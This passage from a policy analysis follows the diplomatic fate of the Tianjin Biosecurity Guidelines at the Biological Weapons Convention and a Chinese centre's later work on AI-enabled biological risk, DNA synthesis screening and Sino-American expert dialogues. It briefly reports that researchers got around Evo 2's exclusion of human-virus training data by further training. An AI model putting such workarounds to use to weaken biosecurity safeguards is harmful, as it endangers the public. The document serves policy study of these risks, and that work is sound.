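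In 2022 the World Health Organization published a framework on the responsible use of the life sciences. Xue writes that the WHO recognised the Guidelines there as high-level principles for countries and institutions that are drawing up codes. In policy writing, "high-level" usually means general rather than detailed, and China and Pakistan themselves had used the term this way in 2021, for guidelines that could inform more specific codes. A China Daily article on the Center's website, *WHO deems Tianjin biosecurity guidelines high-level* (2022), makes the term sound like a mark of quality. Neither Xue nor China Daily reports that the WHO endorsed the text or asked its members to adopt it.

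### The 2022 Review Conference

The BWC's endorsement mattered most to the Center. In their 2021 working paper, China and Pakistan asked the Ninth Review Conference to endorse the Guidelines, encourage their voluntary use, and have members share, before the next Review Conference, their experience of spreading them. They submitted a new version, with co-sponsors, to the preparatory meeting in April 2022. The IAP and the Chinese foreign ministry hosted a side event there, which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2022) advertised in its statement to the meeting.

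The drafters then made their case to scientists in the journal *Trends in Microbiology*. In *The Biological Weapons Convention should endorse the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*, Gronvall, Wang and colleagues argued that the Guidelines needed the kind of support from the BWC, its members and its secretariat that the chemical weapons organisation had given the Hague guidelines. They also reported that the International Union of Biochemistry and Molecular Biology had sent the Guidelines to its members, though this did not amount to an endorsement. All fourteen authors came from the three organisations that wrote the text, so the article shows that the partnership had lasted, but not that the idea had persuaded outsiders.

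The conference opened in Geneva on 28 November 2022. The next day the Chinese foreign ministry sponsored another side event, organised by the Center, Johns Hopkins and the IAP. According to Tianjin University, more than 80 officials took part, and representatives of Pakistan, Brazil, Russia, the Philippines and Cuba spoke in favour of endorsement. Brazil and North Macedonia co-sponsored the new working paper from China and Pakistan. North Macedonia's Ljupčo Gjorgjinski had argued for codes of conduct at the Washington meeting in 2019, so the unofficial talks may have led his country to support the text.

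Xue writes that this last working paper proposed that the BWC approve the Guidelines as a legally binding measure. This seems inconsistent with the rest of the campaign. The 2021 paper called for voluntary use, Li Song encouraged voluntary adoption at the side event, and Xue's own article describes the Guidelines' lack of compulsory force as a strength.

The Ninth BWC Review Conference did not endorse the Guidelines in any form. The decisions in its *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) mention neither the Guidelines nor codes of conduct. The Guidelines appear only in an annex listing the conference's papers, as the title of working paper 61.

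The Review Conference's final document did not endorse the Guidelines. On the last day, Russia refused to accept the draft's political declaration and its article-by-article review of the treaty, and the president dropped both. Guthrie calls this method "consensus by deletion" in CBW Events' *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023). In CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023), he adds that endorsement of the Guidelines had broad support but was lost in the search for consensus, along with a database for assistance and every reference to gender. He does not name any state that objected to the Guidelines themselves, and Russia had spoken in favor of them at the side event.

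### From "endorse" to "acknowledge"

The conference did set up the Working Group that has since been preparing proposals for 2027, and the Guidelines reappeared in its drafts. One paragraph of the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the chair circulated that October, encourages states to promote voluntary codes, ethics education and tools for raising awareness. In the next paragraph, states "welcome" the Guidelines as "one of the useful models" for voluntary use. The draft also proposes an international network for biosecurity education with free teaching materials, which would address a weakness that the surveys of teaching had found.

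When delegates went through the draft that December, the United States could not agree to endorse the Guidelines without mentioning others. This reversed, or at least retreated far from, its position in 2022. CBW Events attributes the shift to political change in the United States. The American objection has some merit on its face, since several countries and professional societies had written codes before 2021. Still, the October wording had already called the Guidelines only one model among several, and naming a few others would have been an easy fix.

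In August 2026, delegates were arguing over a sentence in which states would "acknowledge" the Guidelines, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The United States wanted to delete the sentence, and Russia opposed the deletion. Iran proposed "take note", which in diplomatic usage records that a document exists without expressing an opinion of it. China pointed out that an earlier text had said "endorse" and said it could not accept anything weaker than "acknowledge".

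Even a general encouragement of codes has been difficult to word. In the December 2025 talks, some western European delegations thought it unnecessary to call an activity "voluntary" if the text only encouraged it, and feared the word might weaken the encouragement. Russia wanted a clear distinction between what states must do and what they may do.

The secretariat calculated at the end of the August session that delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft report, formally or informally. This agreement is provisional, because a state can withdraw its agreement to any paragraph if the whole report fails. The group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. If it adopts a report, the 2027 Review Conference must still decide what to do with it. BWC member states have supported voluntary codes in earlier decisions but have not yet made a decision on the Guidelines.

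### Whose fault is it?

Xue blames the United States and the weakness of the treaty. In 2001, after years of negotiation, the United States rejected a protocol that would have added verification to the BWC. It did so on grounds of national security and commercial interests, according to the Center's website, which is run by Tianjin University. Xue argues that the United States has since preferred its own measures and those of its allies, and so has given up its leading role. Xue also considers the treaty poorly suited to a code, because it leaves "peaceful purposes" vague and can do little to promote joint research, while the WHO, the Security Council and other bodies each deal with separate parts of the problem.

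The point about 2001 is fair, and Leonardo Bencini, the Italian president of the 2022 conference, also spoke of a 21-year deadlock. But American unilateralism cannot explain why the Guidelines failed in 2022, when the United States was arguing for them. Xue's article appeared in 2024, before the United States changed its position, and its argument fits the events of 2025 and 2026 much better.

In CBW Events, whose reports on the 2022 conference had Canadian government funding, Guthrie puts more weight on other delegations. He calls that conference a missed opportunity and blames "a very small proportion of delegations". Much of the argument over compliance had concerned Russia's allegations about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, which found no support beyond its closest allies. In 2026 he identified Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected to the general direction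 of the Working Group's draft. But in his account of the August session, it was the United States that opposed the Guidelines, and it was also alone in holding out on how to choose scientific advisers.

The United States has long suspected China of having a biological weapons programme, which China denies. The US government did not give this suspicion as its reason in December 2025, but a voluntary code would do little to reassure a government with that suspicion, and it might not want to give China credit for such a code. China can reply that inspections would be a better way to settle the matter, and that the United States ended the negotiations on verification in 2001.

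## The Center and biological risk from AI

While diplomats in Geneva argued over how to mention the Guidelines, the Center turned to biological risk from AI, which the Guidelines do not cover. In 2025 Zhang signed a statement on AI and biology, and the Center endorsed recommendations to governments on the same subject. Experts from Johns Hopkins supported both.

### How AI could make misuse easier

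A general-purpose AI model, like the one behind a chatbot, learns from a wide range of text and can answer questions about almost any subject, including biology. A biological AI model learns from biological data, such as gene sequences or protein structures, and performs narrower tasks, such as predicting a protein's shape or proposing a new protein.

At a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts in Washington, some participants worried that general-purpose models would help people with little training by supplying knowledge and troubleshooting. Others worried more about biological models, which might let skilled teams attempt things that nobody can do today. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes the first risk as lowering barriers and the second as raising the ceiling. The two risks are starting to merge, because an AI agent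 can use a general-purpose model to plan a project and then run specialised biological tools.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) concludes that the evidence so far that AI helps people is stronger for computer work than for laboratory work. It cites a 2026 study in which novices did eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks on a computer, and those with a language model were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. But in a randomised trial with 153 participants, access to language models did not significantly help novices complete laboratory tasks, although they made modest gains on intermediate steps. Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and find it hard to write down.

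This trial used models from mid-2025, and today's models are considerably stronger, so its result is less reassuring than it looks. A participant at the Washington meeting complained of a similar lag, saying that research that shaped policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and tested models from 2022. Chan and colleagues also cite a newer analysis, according to which the barrier of tacit knowledge is overstated.

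Biological AI models have moved from designing single proteins to designing whole genomes. Researchers used two of them to write genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting phages worked in the laboratory. No published study has reported anyone building and testing a new human pathogen designed by AI. On the whole, the evidence suggests that AI's help to people who already have a laboratory and some training is a greater concern than its help to a complete beginner working alone. The evidence on how long that will remain true is weaker.

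### The statement of July 2025

Zhang was one of about 40 people who signed the AIxBio Global Forum's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences* (2025). The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, published it in July. The other signatories included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the geneticist George Church and Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand. Tom Inglesby and David Relman, who had spoken at the Center's Washington meeting in 2019, also signed.

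The statement warns that AI could help a malicious user design pathogens more dangerous than natural ones, perhaps within a few years if nobody develops adequate safeguards. It also warns that AI could weaken existing defences, such as outbreak detection and checks on DNA orders. It calls on governments, companies, universities, funders and civil society to work together on rules and technical safeguards. It proposes no specific rule, which probably made it easier for so many people to sign.

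NTI lists the signatories' employers only to identify them, so the signature commits Zhang and not the Center.

### The recommendations of December 2025

Five months later, the Center endorsed INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) as an institution. INHR is an organisation registered in the United States, with a branch in Geneva. It runs an unofficial dialogue, mostly about the safety of military AI, with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The participants are retired generals, diplomats, technical experts and business people from 13 countries, including China, India, Russia and the United States.

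In May 2024 the dialogue set up a working group on AI and biology, which met in Thailand, in the United States and online. During 2025 the group consulted other experts at an AI summit and BWC meetings in Geneva, and at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Its members spoke for themselves, and INHR notes that the resulting text does not necessarily reflect all their views. Organisations then decided whether to endorse it. CNAS staff helped to draft the text, but CNAS has a policy of not endorsing such documents.

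Fourteen organisations, counting INHR, endorsed the December version. They included the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the United Service Institution of India, St Petersburg State University and IBBIS, whose board includes Zhang. Three of the others were Chinese or partly Chinese: Concordia AI, the Horizon Insights Center and a photosynthesis laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. An undated copy of INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* omits St Petersburg State University and adds two organisations, but still lists the Center.

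The 20 recommendations cover both general-purpose and biological models, but only harms that could have a global impact. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security takes a similar position. Its *AIxBio* calls for governance to address, at a minimum, AI that could make it much easier to bring back dangerous viruses that are extinct or exist only in laboratories, or that could substantially help people create new agents that could start a pandemic.

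Several recommendations concern testing. Governments should develop standards for evaluating powerful models before release, with stricter measures once a model reaches a set level of capability. They should routinely require the most important evaluations and consider what should happen when a model fails. Developers of biological models might also have to assess the risks before they start building.

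Governments should also be able to red-team models, which means deliberately looking for harmful uses. This is risky in biology, because the surest way to prove that a dangerous design works is to make it. INHR therefore advises against laboratory checks that could create something dangerous and suggests safe substitute experiments.

The advice on open release is more cautious. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Under Recommendation 10, governments would analyse the benefits and risks of releasing weights and consider when limits might be appropriate, for example for some models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data. Governments could follow this recommendation in full without restricting any releases.

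Recommendation 16 calls for rules on checking orders for synthetic DNA, including rules for the makers of desktop machines that produce it. Recommendation 17 is for governments to consider a way to give BWC members scientific advice on AI and other new technologies. Experts were still discussing how to design such a mechanism in August 2026, at a meeting that the UN's disarmament research institute held alongside the Working Group's session (UNIDIR, 2026).

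INHR presented the text at the UN in Geneva on 12 December 2025. According to INHR's *Mitigating Risks from AI x Biosecurity & Recommendations for Governments* (2025), the Center co-sponsored the event. The speakers were Zhang, Anita Cicero of Johns Hopkins and R. S. Panwar, a retired Indian general.

### Do the Guidelines apply to AI developers?

In a footnote on codes of conduct, the recommendations cite the Guidelines as "a useful example and precedent" for preventing misuse without hindering beneficial research. But the Guidelines never mention AI, so developers would have to work out whether the text applies to them.

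The Guidelines' broad definition of "scientists" clearly covers a biologist who trains a model on gene sequences. It probably also covers a software engineer without a biology degree who builds a protein-design model, because the work is biological. The project's managers and funders probably qualify too.

The definition works less well for general-purpose models. An engineer who improves a chatbot does not do biological science in any ordinary sense, even if the chatbot can answer questions about virology. The company's biosecurity testers would count as scientists, but the executives who decide when to release the model might not. This gap is large because general-purpose models are the most likely to help people who have little training.

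The definition covers a researcher who uploads a biological model, because uploading is a way of disseminating results. It probably does not cover a website that hosts models of every kind.

Four of the guidelines are relevant to a university team that has trained a model to design enzymes for washing powder and wants to put the weights online. Under guideline 5, the team should have looked for risks at every stage, including when it chose the training data. Guideline 3 calls for measures against the misuse of data and products, which could reasonably include the model. Under guideline 7, scientists should weigh the benefits of publishing a result against the possible harm, and under guideline 9, the university should have a procedure for assessing such risks.

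The team would still have trouble answering those questions. Researchers know what they are about to publish in a paper, but developers may have to test a model to find out what it can do. The Guidelines do not call for such tests or set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer agrees in advance to add safeguards or delay release. Without a threshold, the team could get a worrying test score and have no agreed way to decide what to do about it.

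The Guidelines also do not deal with model weights, which, unlike a paper, let other people change what the model does. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all domains of life, left viruses known to infect humans out of its training data. Chan and colleagues report that other researchers later got around this safeguard with further training. A developer who considered only the model as released would therefore have missed part of the risk, and nobody can recall weights once others have copied them. In an inventory that Chan and colleagues cite, about three-fifths of the biological AI tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

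These details could reasonably be left to local codes, and a university could add its own thresholds and tests under guideline 5. The footnote may also cite the Guidelines only as a precedent for how experts from rival countries can agree on a voluntary text. They are a good precedent for that, but the recommendations that cite them are a much more useful model for the contents of an AI code.

A short amendment to the Guidelines could add model developers to the definition and model release to guideline 7. But it would reopen the text while BWC members are still arguing over whether to acknowledge it, which may be a reason for the Center to write a separate AI code instead. In a lecture on 1 November 2025, Zhang promoted the Guidelines as a tool for coordinating frontier biotechnology, but the summary from the Chengdu institute that hosted him, AI-HSS (2025), includes no proposals on AI.

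### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

The Center has done more detailed work on DNA synthesis. A gene designed by an AI model is a string of letters in a file, and it can't do anything until somebody makes the physical molecule. Laboratories often order this DNA from a company. Christine Wormuth, who heads NTI, describes synthesis as the point "where digital ideas become physical reality". A check at this stage can work whichever AI model the customer used, or if they used none.

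*Mechanisms and applications of gene synthesis screening* (Wang, Sun and Zhang, 2025) describes how gene synthesis companies check orders under American guidance. The company first compares the ordered sequence with a database of dangerous sequences. If there is a match, it checks the customer's identity, institution and purpose. If doubts remain, it holds the order and reports it to the authorities. The guidance is voluntary, but the US government tried to give it force through research funding, saying that scientists with federal grants should buy only from companies that follow it.

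Companies usually check only sequences above a certain length, measured in nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA. A lower threshold helps them catch more sequences of concern but makes screening more expensive, because short sequences often match harmless organisms too. The 2010 American guidance set the threshold at 200 nucleotides. Partly because short pieces had become easier to join, the 2023 version lowered it to 50, to be phased in over three years.

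In October 2025, Zhang presented findings from the Center's survey of Chinese DNA companies. Some used a screening threshold of 50 nucleotides and others 200, so one company might check an order that another would not. The companies used different software with local databases, and updated some of these only once a year. They relied too heavily on who the customer was and had too little expert judgement available. They also applied lower standards to domestic orders than to international ones.

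Zhang's slides suggest that money explains part of this. A company typically makes the DNA in about a day, and the checks do not keep up with production. Profit margins are very low, so a company that stops to investigate an order risks losing the customer to a faster rival. Companies also worry about the cost of compulsory checks. In 2023 the Chinese market was worth 0.9 billion yuan, about an eighth of the world market of 7.16 billion.

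Foreign rules may also help explain the gap between domestic and international orders. A Chinese company has a reason to meet American standards when it wants customers with American federal grants, but not when it sells to a laboratory in Shanghai. If so, voluntary standards work where buyers demand them, and Chinese funders could create the same pressure at home by setting conditions on their own grants.

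These findings need some caution. Zhang's summary lists the problems but not how many companies have each one. It also dates the survey from September 2004 to March 2025, and 2004 is probably a misprint for 2024. The review by Wang and colleagues, published a month before Zhang's talk, analyses rules and platforms but does not report the survey's results.

Patchy checks are common among companies outside China too. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, report that only a small fraction of more than 700 known DNA providers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. Some of the others may screen without disclosing it, but customers and regulators cannot easily tell.

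Wang and colleagues want China to build its own screening system soon. They object to the existing international platforms mainly because many follow American guidance, which includes American export controls. A platform may therefore flag a Chinese customer because of US trade policy, even if the order poses no biological risk. They also worry about sending data on Chinese orders abroad. They propose that companies screen orders locally first, that the authorities review data transfers, and that customers have a way to complain.

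The objection is reasonable, since a trade restriction doesn't reliably show whether a biologist is dangerous. But separate national systems could make it harder to compare standards or to notice a customer who tries several countries. The paper also says China should help write international standards. These would reduce the problem if countries agreed on what to check and kept only the customer data at home. Zhang is well placed to pursue this through IBBIS, which provides free screening software and works on common standards.

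Another weakness of screening is that it works largely by comparing an order with known dangerous sequences, and AI can design working sequences that look quite different from known ones. No national system will remove this weakness, and Wang and colleagues accept that screening has to work alongside other controls. For now, though, the problems Zhang described are mostly more basic, and companies could fix many of them with common thresholds, better databases and more staff.

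### A separate dialogue on the same problem

Another group of Chinese and American experts has gone further than INHR on DNA synthesis. They meet in a Track II dialogue that NTI runs with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA). NTI reported that more than 20 experts met online on 2 April 2024 to discuss key terms, the governance of dual-use research and possible cooperation. The two organisations held another meeting in Beijing in November 2025 and later published the *CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity*.

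The statement makes seven requests of the international community, including joint assessments of the risks from AI and biology and technical safeguards on AI tools. It calls for experts from different countries to jointly develop standards for overseeing dual-use research. It also calls for mandatory checks on DNA synthesis orders and customers, in line with each country's laws. INHR's text gives governments more discretion, since it calls for screening policies and suggests what those policies "could include".

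The two organisations also agreed that nobody should ever create mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. The statement focuses on misuse by non-state actors, which both sides can oppose without discussing each other's suspected weapons programmes. This focus probably helped them agree, but it leaves out the issue that has caused the most distrust between the two governments.

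It is unclear whether the Center took part. NTI describes the participants only as experts from universities, industry and non-governmental organisations, and names just the two co-chairs, Jaime Yassif and Dai Huaicheng. Zhang had signed the NTI-published statement a few months earlier, so an invitation would have been natural.

The December 2025 Geneva event is the Center's latest public activity on AI that is easy to find. Johns Hopkins continued to publish on the subject in 2026, including a March paper on classifying biological data by risk and governing its use in AI systems.
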